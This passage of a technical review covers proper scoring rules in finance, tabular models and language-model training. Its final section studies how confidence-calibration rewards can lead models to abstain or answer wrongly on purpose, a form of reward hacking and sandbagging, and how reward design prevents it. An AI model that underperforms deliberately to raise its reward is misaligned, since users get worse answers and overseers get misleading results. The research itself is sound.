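Martin and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the model's mean fixed at zero. Zero is the true mean, but with 3 degrees of freedom, the learner fitted to the lowest 10% of returns now had a loss of 0.565 on them, barely better than the log learner's 0.568. The learner fitted to the *highest* 10% did slightly better than both on those same returns, at 0.564. Of the six fits, only the CRPS fit still did best under its own rule.

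A model with a fixed mean can't shift its curve to fit extreme returns. In the constant-volatility example, the tail rule lowers the expected tail loss by 0.062 compared with the log rule if the mean is free, but by only 0.002 if it is fixed. A symmetric model with a fixed mean can widen its lower tail only by widening its upper tail equally. The true distribution is also symmetric, so the rules for the lowest and highest 10% have the same best approximation, and the difference between 0.565 and 0.564 is due to chance. The log learner did worse even under the log rule, with 2.335 against 2.329 for the learner fitted to the lowest 10%, which could not happen with unlimited data.

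Martin and colleagues conclude that matching helps only if the model is flexible enough to produce forecasts that score well under the rule, and that the gain then grows with the degree of misspecification. They also estimated how many forecasts a standard test would need to detect the gain. With a free mean and 3 degrees of freedom, about 20 forecasts are enough to distinguish a fit to one tail from a fit to the other. Distinguishing a tail fit from the log fit under the tail rule takes more than 1,500. With the mean fixed, 5,000 were not enough for any of the pairs they tested.

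### Combined models and real returns

As with tailoring for yes-or-no outcomes, matching should help flexible models less. Martin and colleagues tested this with weighted combinations of three simple models, choosing the weights from 50 forecasts at a time. For a simulated series with normal or Student t shocks, the log fit had the lowest average loss under all six rules, which they attribute to its efficiency when a model is nearly right. With skewed shocks, which none of the three models can represent, matching helped again in the tails, lowering the loss for the highest 10% of outcomes from 0.207 to 0.191. But the CRPS fit did worse than the log fit under the CRPS, with a loss of 0.528 compared with 0.472.

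They also forecast 3,560 daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from March 2006 to May 2020, which includes the financial crisis and the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The table gives the average loss for the lowest 10% of returns.

| Model | Fitted with the log rule | Fitted to the lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, constant variance | 0.475 | 0.403 |
| Normal, variance depends on past returns and variance | 0.359 | 0.337 |
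| Random variance with occasional jumps | 0.414 | 0.413 |
| Combination of all three | 0.366 | 0.348 |

Matching helped the crudest model most, but switching to the second model lowered the tail loss more, even when the second model was fitted with the log rule. Matching also worsened forecasts outside the tail much more than it improved them inside it. Fitting the second model to the lowest 10% lowered its tail loss by 0.022 but raised its ordinary log loss from 1.57 to 2.26, and fitting it to the highest 10% raised its log loss to 6.44.

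### Why forecasters need to know the exact rule

Patton (2014), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, argues that whoever requests a forecast should announce the exact scoring rule in advance, because a forecaster can tailor her forecast to the rule only if she knows it. He proves that, given enough forecasts to compare, every proper rule ranks two forecasters in the same order if both have correct models, neither model contains estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the rule.

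One of his simulations covers 10,000 days of returns with changing volatility and a longer left tail than right. The first forecaster reports a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the variance of the last 100 days. The second reports the last 100 returns themselves, each with a probability of 1%. The first has the wrong shape, while the second can capture the skew but is much noisier. Patton scored both with a CRPS that multiplies the squared error at each threshold z by

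λΦ(z) + (1 − λ)(1 − Φ(z)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With λ = 0.5, all thresholds count equally and the normal forecaster wins. When λ is below about 0.25, so that the far left counts more than three times as much as the far right, the forecaster who repeats past returns wins.

Estimation error can also reverse a ranking. In another of Patton's simulations, the forecasts are single numbers, scored with losses for which the true average is the best report. A simple, slightly wrong model, which predicts that the next value will equal the current one, does better under squared error than the correct model, whose six coefficients Patton estimated from 100 values. The correct model does better under losses that put much more weight on extreme values.

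He also shows how the loss changes a wrong model's predictions. Suppose the outcome is x² plus noise, x is normal with a mean and variance of 1, and the forecaster fits a straight line. Squared error gives the line 2x. A loss that puts more weight on low forecasts gives 0.75 + x, and one that puts more weight on high forecasts gives −3 + 4x. At x = 3, where the true average is 9, the three lines predict 6, 3.75 and 9. At x = 0, where the true average is 0, they predict 0, 0.75 and −3.

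### Neural networks pretrained on tables

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained on many tables to predict one column from the others. They can make predictions for a new table without further training. Some output a whole distribution for each row, which makes them far more flexible than the models of Martin and colleagues. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) fine-tuned copies of one such network, RealTabPFN v2.5, with different scoring rules.

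Many of these rules belong to the energy score family,

E|X − y|^β − ½ E|X − X′|^β,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Setting β to 1 gives the CRPS, and as β approaches 2 the score approaches the squared error of the forecast's mean. A larger β penalises big misses more. Suppose one forecaster names a single number that is always 0.1 off, while another is exactly right except in one case out of 15, when she is off by 2. The second forecaster scores better if β is below about 0.9, and the first scores better if it is above.

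When Landsgesell and colleagues judged the fine-tuned copies with a given β, the copy fine-tuned with that β often did not rank first. The copy fine-tuned with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every β they used for judging. Fine-tuning on squared error reduced the root mean squared error of the predicted mean by about 1% on average, with smaller gains or losses on scores from the density-power family.

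The experiments don't show why matching failed. Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the training rule interacts with settings such as the length of training and the network's capacity, and they recommend choosing the rule by experiment, like any other setting. The combined models of Martin and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that a flexible network may have little error left to redistribute, so differences in how well the network trains under each rule could matter more.

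*ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a companion benchmark, compared models on 101 data sets, with at most 2,400 training rows in each split. In the September 2026 results, the fine-tuned copy that did best under the CRPS had been trained with a different rule, which replaces the CRPS's squared error at each threshold with the log loss. Its average rank was 11.1, compared with 18.2 for the original network, but by the benchmark's measure of effect size, both networks differed only negligibly from the top model. Two newer networks, EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3, had average ranks of 8.7, better than any of the fine-tuned copies.

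## Language models trained word by word under three rules

A language model reports a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. To generate text, a program draws a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train nearly all such models under the log rule, so what we know about the other rules comes from a few experiments.

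### Why the log rule became standard

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. The log loss of the whole text is therefore the sum of the log losses of its tokens:

−log q(x) = −Σ log q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

The log score requires only the probability of the text that occurred. The Brier and spherical rules, applied to whole texts, also require the squared probability of every text that could have occurred. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, too many to enumerate. In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) give this as the main reason only the log rule came into wide use for generating language.

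Scoring each token's report separately avoids a sum of squares over all possible texts. The sum then runs only over the vocabulary, whose probabilities the model already computes. Each token-level loss is lowest only when every token's probability is correct given the text before it, which makes the probabilities of whole texts correct too.

### What the sum of token losses measures

A model that can't get every report right minimises the sum of its token divergences, averaged over the contexts that occur in real text. Under the log rule, this sum equals the divergence between the true distribution p and the reported distribution q over whole texts, because the logarithm of p(x)/q(x) for a text x is a sum over its tokens.

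The other rules lack this property. Consider texts of two words, a and b, and suppose the model already predicts the first word correctly. The two ways of applying the Brier rule then give these divergences:

Token by token: Σ p(a) Σ (p(b|a) − q(b|a))²

Whole text: Σ p(a)² Σ (p(b|a) − q(b|a))²

Suppose the first word is "the" 90% of the time and "a" 10% of the time, and that two second words are equally likely after either. The model gives them 55% and 45% after "the", and 70% and 30% after "a". If it has room to correct only one of these errors, the best choice depends on how we apply the rule:

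| Extra loss from the error | After "the" | After "a" | Error to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, either way | 0.0045 | 0.0087 | After "a" |
| Brier, token by token | 0.0045 | 0.0080 | After "a" |
| Brier, whole text | 0.0041 | 0.0008 | After "the" |

On longer texts, the squared weights would make the whole-text Brier rule almost useless for training. Any particular context of ten or more tokens is extremely rare, so nearly all the weight would fall on the first few tokens. The token-level version is more practical, but it is a different rule with a different best approximation.

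### The softmax bottleneck

Language models have a capacity limit in their last layer. The rest of the network condenses the context into a list of d numbers, h, and the last layer holds a fixed list of d weights, wᵢ, for each token. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results to get a score, wᵢ·h. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(wᵢ·h). The vocabulary is usually many times larger than d, so the model can't produce most distributions over it.

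*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) expresses the limit in terms of the rank of a table of true log-probabilities, with a row for each context and a column for each token. The rank is the smallest number of rows from which all the others can be built as weighted sums. If it exceeds d + 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. The paper conjectures that natural language has a high rank. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck via Learnable Monotonic Pointwise Non-linearities* (2019) adds that the severity of the bottleneck depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. For a trained model, that distance is the divergence of its scoring rule.

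A tiny model from Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, makes this concrete. It has three tokens, with weights of 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and h is a single number. Suppose that in some context the first token never occurs, the second occurs 70% of the time and the third 30%. The best reports, rounded to whole percentages, are:

| Token | Truth | Log | Brier | Spherical |
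|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 33% | 20% | near 0% |
| Second | 70% | 49% | 78% | near 100% |
| Third | 30% | 17% | 2% | near 0% |

Raising h favours the second token. But the first token's weight lies between the other two, so at any positive h the model gives the first token more probability than the third. Under the log rule, the model keeps a substantial probability on the third token, and therefore also puts 33% on the first token, which never occurs. This is another case of mass-covering. Under the Brier rule, the model gives the third token little probability. Under the spherical rule, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so there is no best h and the report approaches certainty on the second token.

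A program that generates text from the log report would produce an impossible token a third of the time. With the Brier report, it would do so a fifth of the time, but it would hardly ever produce the third token, which should appear 30% of the time.

### Why programs discard unlikely tokens

Small errors of this kind barely affect the log loss but can spoil generated text. If a model puts 1% of its probability on nonsense at every step, its average loss per token rises by only about 0.01, yet 63% of its 100-token texts will contain at least one nonsensical token. Most programs therefore use truncated sampling, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before drawing the next token.

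Finlayson and colleagues prove that a cutoff can work. Suppose the model never understates a token's true probability by more than a factor of k. The tokens other than i then receive at least (1 − pᵢ)/k between them, which leaves token i with at most

qᵢ ≤ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)/k.

For an impossible token, pᵢ is zero and the limit is 1 − 1/k. A program that discards every token whose predicted probability is at or below that limit never produces an impossible one. The log rule suits this argument because it heavily penalises understating a probability by a large factor.

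However, the guarantee is weak at realistic cutoffs. A cutoff of 0.1% is guaranteed to work only if the model never understates a probability by more than a factor of about 1.001. In the tiny model, k is about 1.7, so the guaranteed cutoff is about 42%, which would discard both the first and third tokens. No cutoff could remove the first token and keep the third, because the first has the higher reported probability.

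To separate such tokens, Finlayson and colleagues use a property of the log rule. The slope of the expected log loss with respect to h is Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)wᵢ, which must be zero at the best report, so

Σ pᵢwᵢ = Σ qᵢwᵢ.

A token must be possible if every distribution that satisfies this equation gives it some probability. The paper's sampler combines this test with the limit on understatement and rejects any token that fails. In the tiny model, it rejects the first token and keeps the other two. The test assumes training under the log rule. The log report has the same average weight as the truth, 0.584, while the Brier report has an average weight of 0.668.

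Finlayson and colleagues tried the new sampler on four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, by having it continue 5,000 passages of web text. With strict cutoffs, the new sampler raised a measure of similarity to human writing by 1.8 to 2.8 points out of 100 at every size. With each method's best cutoff, neither was consistently better. In one comparison of strict cutoffs, human judges preferred the new sampler 48% of the time and the ordinary one 47%. The researchers think the stronger evidence is that similarity to human writing rose as they enforced more of the equations.

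A model could also avoid impossible tokens by giving them a probability of exactly zero. Softmax never does this, but an alternative called sparsemax can. Shao and colleagues show that the loss usually paired with sparsemax is the token-level Brier rule, apart from a constant and a change of scale, as long as the correct token gets some probability. If the correct token gets exactly zero, the gradient of the Brier loss cannot raise it, so training needs a modified loss.

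### Later tests of the bottleneck

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether the last layer limits trained models. He counted which tokens followed about 84,000 strings in the public training text of the Pythia models. He then fitted an output layer of rank 2,560, the size in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and let h take any value for each string. This layer matched the counts far more closely than even the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. The last layer therefore seems to explain little of the models' error, at least on these strings. A real model makes about 300 billion predictions in training, and Izzo leaves open whether such a low rank would be enough for many more contexts.

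His results do support the claim that log-trained models spread probability too widely. For instance, the tag "<type>" occurs 18,562 times in the training text. The next token is about as unpredictable as an even choice among 47 tokens, but the largest model's report is as uncertain as an even choice among about 970. Among frequent strings, the less predictable the next token was, the worse the model matched the counts.

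Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, argue that the last layer limits models mainly by obstructing training. They prove that even with d = 2, a model can give the most likely token in every context almost exactly the right probability. But during training, the errors on tens of thousands of tokens have to pass back through only d numbers, and in several model families 95–99% of the error signal, measured by its length, was lost. This loss isn't necessarily waste, because the lost part is exactly the part that no small change in h could correct.

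Their experiments are more informative. In one, they trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the last layer. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times faster. A lower rank also restricts what a model can report, so this comparison mixes the effects of capacity and optimisation. To separate them, a second experiment used texts that each repeat a single token. A model with d = 576 could in principle learn this pattern almost perfectly for any vocabulary size, but with 131,072 tokens it failed to do so at every learning rate they tried.

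### Translation and summarisation under each rule

Shao and colleagues first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch under each rule. The log rule gave the fastest progress and the best results on all three data sets, followed by the spherical rule and then the Brier rule.

This order matches the size of the training signal at the start of training. When a model gives 32,000 tokens equal probability, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is about −1 under the log rule, −0.006 under the spherical rule and −0.00006 under the Brier rule. The usual training methods partly compensate for small slopes, so the real slowdown is much smaller than the ratios between these slopes. Shao and colleagues also note that they kept settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the log rule.

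They then used the other two rules only for the last part of training. For the purpose-built models, they started from a checkpoint trained with the log rule and switched rules for the last 20,000 to 50,000 steps, keeping the total number of steps the same. They also changed the rule for LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, but only during the final tuning on 52,000 instructions with example answers. These language models have 7 and 13 billion parameters and were already well behind the leading models in 2024. BLEU and ROUGE measure how much a translation or summary overlaps with a human one, so higher scores are better.

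| Test | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built, English to German (BLEU) | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Purpose-built, English to French (BLEU) | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Purpose-built, news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 39.7 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, average of four translation tasks (BLEU) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, same four tasks (BLEU) | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, news summaries (ROUGE-1) | 28.7 | 32.2 | 30.9 |

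The gains are small for the purpose-built models and much larger for LLaMA-7B. When tuned with either new rule, LLaMA-7B slightly outscored the larger log-tuned model on translation. On a set of open-ended questions, the models tuned with the Brier and spherical rules did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information, while the log-tuned models did better at writing, role play and science.

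All these translations came from beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once and keeps those with the best total score. The score is normally the log-probability, but Shao and colleagues also tried token-level Brier and spherical scores on the English to German task:

| Last stage of training | Log search | Brier search | Spherical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 27.61 | 27.56 | 27.23 |
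| Brier | 28.01 | 27.95 | 27.53 |
| Spherical | 28.07 | 27.40 | 27.78 |

Searching by log-probability worked best for every model, including those whose training had ended with another rule.

### Better translations without better probabilities

BLEU scores one finished translation, so it depends on which tokens the model ranks highest and only indirectly on their probabilities. If a model squared all its probabilities and rescaled them to add up to one, a report of 70% and 30% would become 84% and 16%. A program that always took the most likely token would still produce the same text.

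For comparison, Shao and colleagues trained models with an improper rule from their earlier work, under which the best report is more concentrated than the true distribution. These models scored 27.8 on English-to-German translation, higher than those trained with the log rule, and had the best result of any method on one of the three summary measures. A model can therefore score higher on these tests while reporting less honest probabilities.

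When Shao and colleagues fine-tuned models under the Brier or spherical rule, the Brier score, the spherical score and BLEU all improved on the test set, but the log score became much worse. They suggest that training under different rules takes conflicting paths towards the same optimum, and that changing the rule may free a model that is stuck.

But if the model can't represent the truth, moving from the log rule's best approximation towards the Brier rule's would produce the same trade-off, improving the Brier score and worsening the log score. The trade-off could also be temporary, and only much longer training would show which explanation is right.

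### How flat the bounded rules are

An example from the same paper isolates the effect of optimisation. Developers often use label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by mixing a little uniform probability into the training target. With 100 labels and 10% smoothing, the target is 90.1% for the correct label and 0.1% for each of the other 99. The table gives the extra expected loss for three reports that differ from this target.

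| Report | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the correct label | infinite | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001% for each other label | 0.36 | 0.0097 | 0.0001 |
| 1% for every label | 3.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The log rule gives an infinite penalty for ignoring the smoothing completely, as in the first row. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the second row is more realistic. In that row, the penalty is about 9% of the penalty for a uniform report under the log rule, 1% under the Brier rule and less than 0.01% under the spherical rule. The unrounded spherical values in the first two rows are about 0.00005.

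All three rules have the same best report here, because the model can represent the target. A model trained under the spherical rule may still end up far from the target in its small probabilities, because correcting them improves the score by almost nothing. In the three-token model, the reports would differ even with perfect training.

The flatness also affected translation scores. On ten small translation data sets, log training with smoothing gave an average BLEU of 33.9. Fine-tuning with the smoothed Brier rule gave 33.8, so the smoothing had little effect. Shao and colleagues then added a log penalty for any token whose probability fell below its smoothed minimum, and the average rose to 34.5. The same addition raised the spherical rule's average from 33.9 to 34.4.

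### Non-log training since 2025

Some later work uses losses that are not proper scoring rules. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight language models with several losses, including minus the probability of the correct token. A model minimizes its expected value of that loss by putting 100% on the most likely token. Across 27 benchmarks, such losses consistently beat the log rule when the model was already strong at the task, while the log rule did better when the model was weak. For models in between, no loss was always best.

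Li and colleagues say that the successful losses give less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The Brier and spherical rules also produce very small gradients when the correct token has a low probability. So the gains with LLaMA may have come from ignoring surprising tokens in the tuning data, which an improper rule could also do.

Other models can't be trained with the log rule because they can't compute the probabilities of their outputs. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compress four tokens into a list of 128 numbers and train a model to predict the next list. Their model has this limitation, so they train it with the energy score, which needs only random samples from the model. They report performance comparable to strong ordinary models with much less computation.

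To compare the two kinds of model, they estimate a Brier score from samples as well. The sum of squared probabilities is the chance that two independent samples are identical. If y is the real text and x₁ and x₂ are samples, then

1{x₁ = y} + 1{x₂ = y} − 1{x₁ = x₂}

has an expected value of 2q(y) − Σ q(x)², which is one minus the Brier loss. For long texts this would almost always be zero, so they apply it to runs of one to four tokens and combine the results. Across ordinary log-trained models at different stages of training, the combined score had a correlation of −0.966 with the log loss, so models with a lower log loss almost always had a better Brier score.

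That agreement is consistent with the conflict between the two scores in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. As a model learns under one rule, its reports generally get closer to the truth by any measure. A conflict is more likely when a model already well trained under one rule is then trained under another.

*Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) applies the Brier rule to models that write by gradually removing noise from a whole passage. Each token has a fixed vector, and the model predicts the average of these vectors weighted by its token probabilities. The squared error of that average is proper but not strictly proper, because different sets of probabilities can give the same average. In the paper's example, two reports have the same squared error, but half the Brier loss is 0.27 for one and 0.57 for the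 other.

Further training of the same pretrained models with the Brier rule gave lower generative perplexity on two data sets than equal amounts of training with either the squared vector error or the log rule. Generative perplexity is low when another language model assigns the generated text high probability. Like BLEU, it evaluates the generated text, not the probabilities the model assigned when generating it.

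In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real yes-or-no events, grading their probabilities directly under five proper rules. The model trained with the log rule had the best log score and the lowest calibration error, and the model trained with the Brier rule had the best Brier score. Calibration differed more between the rules than overall accuracy did.

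## Language models rewarded for stating their confidence

A language model can also state a probability in words, for example by answering a question and adding that it is 70% sure. This is a forecast of whether the answer is correct, so the scoring rules for yes-or-no outcomes apply directly. Unlike a weather forecaster, however, the model influences the outcome it forecasts, because it chooses the answer.

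Developers often use reinforcement learning to train models to answer difficult questions. The model writes several answers to each question, a program gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

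### Correctness minus a Brier penalty

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If the model states a confidence of c, its reward is

Correct answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

Wrong answer: −c².

The squared error here is half the Brier loss. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states confidence c, the expected reward is 2pc − c². This is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

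Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two passages, which come mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two relevant passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's accuracy and its confidence.

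| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other data sets | Calibration error, six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly and removed most of the calibration error on HotpotQA, but much of the error remained on unfamiliar questions. In an experiment on mathematics, the penalty reduced the calibration error from 26 points to 10.

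### When deliberate wrong answers pay

Rewarding a model for calibration alone would be a mistake, because it can score better by not attempting an answer. Suppose the only reward is the Brier penalty and the model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If it attempts an answer and states 60% confidence, its expected reward is −0.24. If it answers "Unknown" and states 0%, its reward is 0.

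Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model that states its true chance p earns on average

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p).

Under a proper reward, a tiny change in the stated confidence around p has no first-order effect on the expected reward, so the slope of V is f(p) − g(p). Better answers therefore have a higher expected reward as long as a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. Since f rises and g falls as confidence increases, it is enough to check that f(0) ≥ g(0).

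The reward of Damani and colleagues just meets the condition, because both sides are zero. Doubling its Brier penalty lowers f(0) to −1, so the reward no longer meets it. The expected reward is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. With a log penalty, f(0) is minus infinity, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough. If the bonus is 1, a model gets a higher expected reward by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its chance of success is below about 65%.

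Damani and colleagues had already ruled out the log penalty and proved that any bounded rule works if the bonus is large enough. Tan and colleagues' condition is more exact because it also allows some unbounded penalties. The penalty for a confident wrong answer can grow without limit, as long as an unconfident correct answer isn't penalized more than an unconfident wrong one.

To test the condition, Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 on HotpotQA, on a similar modified version of it with missing passages, and on two collections of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

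| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67% | 42% | 66% | 42% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 67% | 41% | 65% | 42% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 67% | 0% | 65% | 29% |
| Correctness minus log | 63% | 0% | 65% | 10% |
| Brier or log penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two rewards with oversized penalties lowered accuracy most on the data sets where ordinary training reaches only 42%. On modified HotpotQA, the model gave up more often on harder questions. Doubling the Brier penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% when both relevant passages were present, but by half, from 20% to 10%, when both were missing. Calibration measures would not reveal the problem, since the models trained on a penalty alone had calibration errors of about half a point.

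A stronger model has less to gain from wrong answers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 reached 79% on DeepMath with the same log penalty that reduced Qwen 2.5 to zero. However, Qwen 3's DeepMath results are hard to compare because many answers were badly formatted.

Developers sometimes want a model to decline to answer rather than guess. Tan and colleagues propose subtracting f(a) from the reward for correct answers and g(a) from the reward for wrong ones, with the aim that the model attempts an answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a. The real threshold is higher. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, V(p) becomes (p − a)², which equals a² for a certainly wrong answer and exceeds a² only when p is above 2a. If the developer sets a at 30%, the model does better to decline whenever its chance of being right is below 60%.

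### Penalties that lean one way

The rewards that pass the test still differ in how they penalize errors in the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues define the miscalibration penalty as the expected reward the model loses by stating c instead of p, which is the divergence of the scoring rule. They call it an overconfidence penalty if c is above p and an underconfidence penalty if c is below p. A reward has an underconfidence bias if the penalty for overstating the chance is always larger than the penalty for understating it by the same amount, and an overconfidence bias if it is always smaller.

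Their main example of an underconfidence bias is the Brier-log hybrid, which gives a reward of c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one. Its miscalibration penalty is

p − c + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − c)].

If the true chance is 70%, the penalty is 0.130 for stating 90% and 0.047 for stating 50%. Under the reward used by Damani and colleagues, both penalties are 0.04.

The hybrid is at one end of a range of rewards, with the Brier rule in the middle. Two families, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, fill the rest of the range, and k sets how far each reward is from the Brier rule. The next table gives each reward's threshold weight and its penalties when the true chance is 70%.

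| Reward | Threshold weight at t, up to scale | Stating 90% | Stating 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | none | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 1/(1 + 1000t) | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 1/(1 + 4t) | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 1/(1 + t) | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| Correctness minus Brier | constant | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 1/(2 − t) | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 1/(5 − 4t) | 0.081 | 0.049 |
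| Brier-log hybrid | 1/(1 − t) | 0.130 | 0.047 |

If a rule's weight rises all the way from 0 to 1, it penalizes overstating the chance more than understating it by the same amount, whatever the true chance. The log rule does this only when the true chance is above 50%, and penalizes understating more when it is below 50%. For example, if the true chance is 30%, the log rule penalizes stating 50% less than stating 10%, while the hybrid penalizes it more.

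The hybrid adds a fixed bonus of 1 for a correct answer to the asymmetric rule with weight 1/(1 − t) that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their simulated curves. In the stormy coast example, that rule favoured the restaurant owner, who had a high threshold, at the expense of the fisherman, who had a low one. If a model can't state the right confidence in every case, the hybrid similarly favours people who rely on an answer only when its stated confidence is high.

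The weight arises naturally from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues designed. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being correct is at least the threshold t. At a threshold of 90%, one mistake cancels nine correct answers. Tan and colleagues show that averaging over such quizzes always gives a reward that passes their test. If every threshold counts equally, the average is exactly the hybrid. The hybrid's lean comes from the quiz's scoring, which gives mistakes a very large penalty at high thresholds while keeping a correct answer worth 1 point.

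### What the models learned to state

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 for 500 steps under each reward, with 64 questions per step and eight answers to each question. The model gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, a scale fine enough that the gaps between levels hardly mattered. They also trained Qwen 3 on modified HotpotQA and DeepMath, and Gemma 4, another small model, on modified HotpotQA only. They left out the usual step of rescaling rewards by their spread because earlier work had found that it causes overconfidence.

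The table shows accuracy minus average stated confidence in percentage points, so negative numbers indicate overconfidence. The first four columns are for Qwen 2.5.

| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA | Qwen 3, modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | −32 | −57 | −33 | −55 | −38 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | −18 | −8 | −33 | −23 | −33 |
| Overconfidence-4 | −4 | −1 | −13 | −1 | −21 |
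| Overconfidence-1 | −2 | +3 | −16 | −12 | −14 |
| Correctness minus Brier | −2 | +1 | −12 | −6 | −15 |
| Underconfidence-1 | −2 | −2 | −12 | −8 | −14 |
| Underconfidence-4 | +4 | +4 | −11 | −6 | −16 |
| Brier-log hybrid | −1 | +3 | −11 | −5 | −18 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that rewards nearer the overconfident end tend to produce more overconfident models, and they report similar trends for Gemma 4. The top two rows clearly support this, but the pattern is much weaker in the rows below. Replacing the Brier penalty with the hybrid moves Qwen 2.5 towards underconfidence on all four data sets, but only by 1.5 to 1.9 points, and it moves Qwen 3 towards overconfidence by 2.6 points. On modified HotpotQA, Overconfidence-4 leaves Qwen 2.5 less overconfident than any other reward does. Only one model was trained for each combination, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

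The overconfident end, at the top of the table, has both the strongest lean and the smallest penalties. At a true chance of 70%, the Overconfidence-1000 penalties are about a tenth to a seventh of the Brier penalties. A model trained under this reward might stay overconfident simply because it gains so little by changing.

The calibration error, which ignores the direction of the bias, changes in a similar way. For Qwen 2.5, training on correctness alone gives errors of 32 points on BigMath, 57 on DeepMath, 33 on HotpotQA and 55 on modified HotpotQA. The Brier penalty reduces these to 2, 5, 12 and 6, and the hybrid to 5, 3, 11 and 5.

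A small average bias can hide larger biases on easy and hard problems. Under the hybrid, Qwen 2.5 is underconfident by 10 points on the easiest third of BigMath and overconfident by 17 points on the hardest third. Its reports aren't necessarily miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model that can't always tell easy problems from hard ones will show the same pattern by stating middling confidence for both.

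The hybrid also left Qwen 2.5 with an accuracy of only 26% on DeepMath, compared with 41% under the Brier penalty. Deliberate wrong answers can't explain this, since the hybrid passes the test. The slope of V suggests that the hybrid gave the model less incentive to improve from its initial accuracy of about 16%. Once the model's stated confidence matches an accuracy that low, a small improvement in accuracy earns about 0.18 times as much as it does under correctness alone, compared with 0.33 times under the Brier penalty.

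### Limited capacity or incomplete training

Under all of these rewards except the one for correctness alone, a model can systematically overstate or understate its confidence only if something prevents it from stating the number that maximizes its expected reward. By the averaging result, a model whose chance of success is equally likely to be 50% or 90% does best to state 70% under every strictly proper reward. This contradicts Tan and colleagues' suggestion that a model unsure of its own chance of success has an incentive to err in the direction with the smaller penalty.

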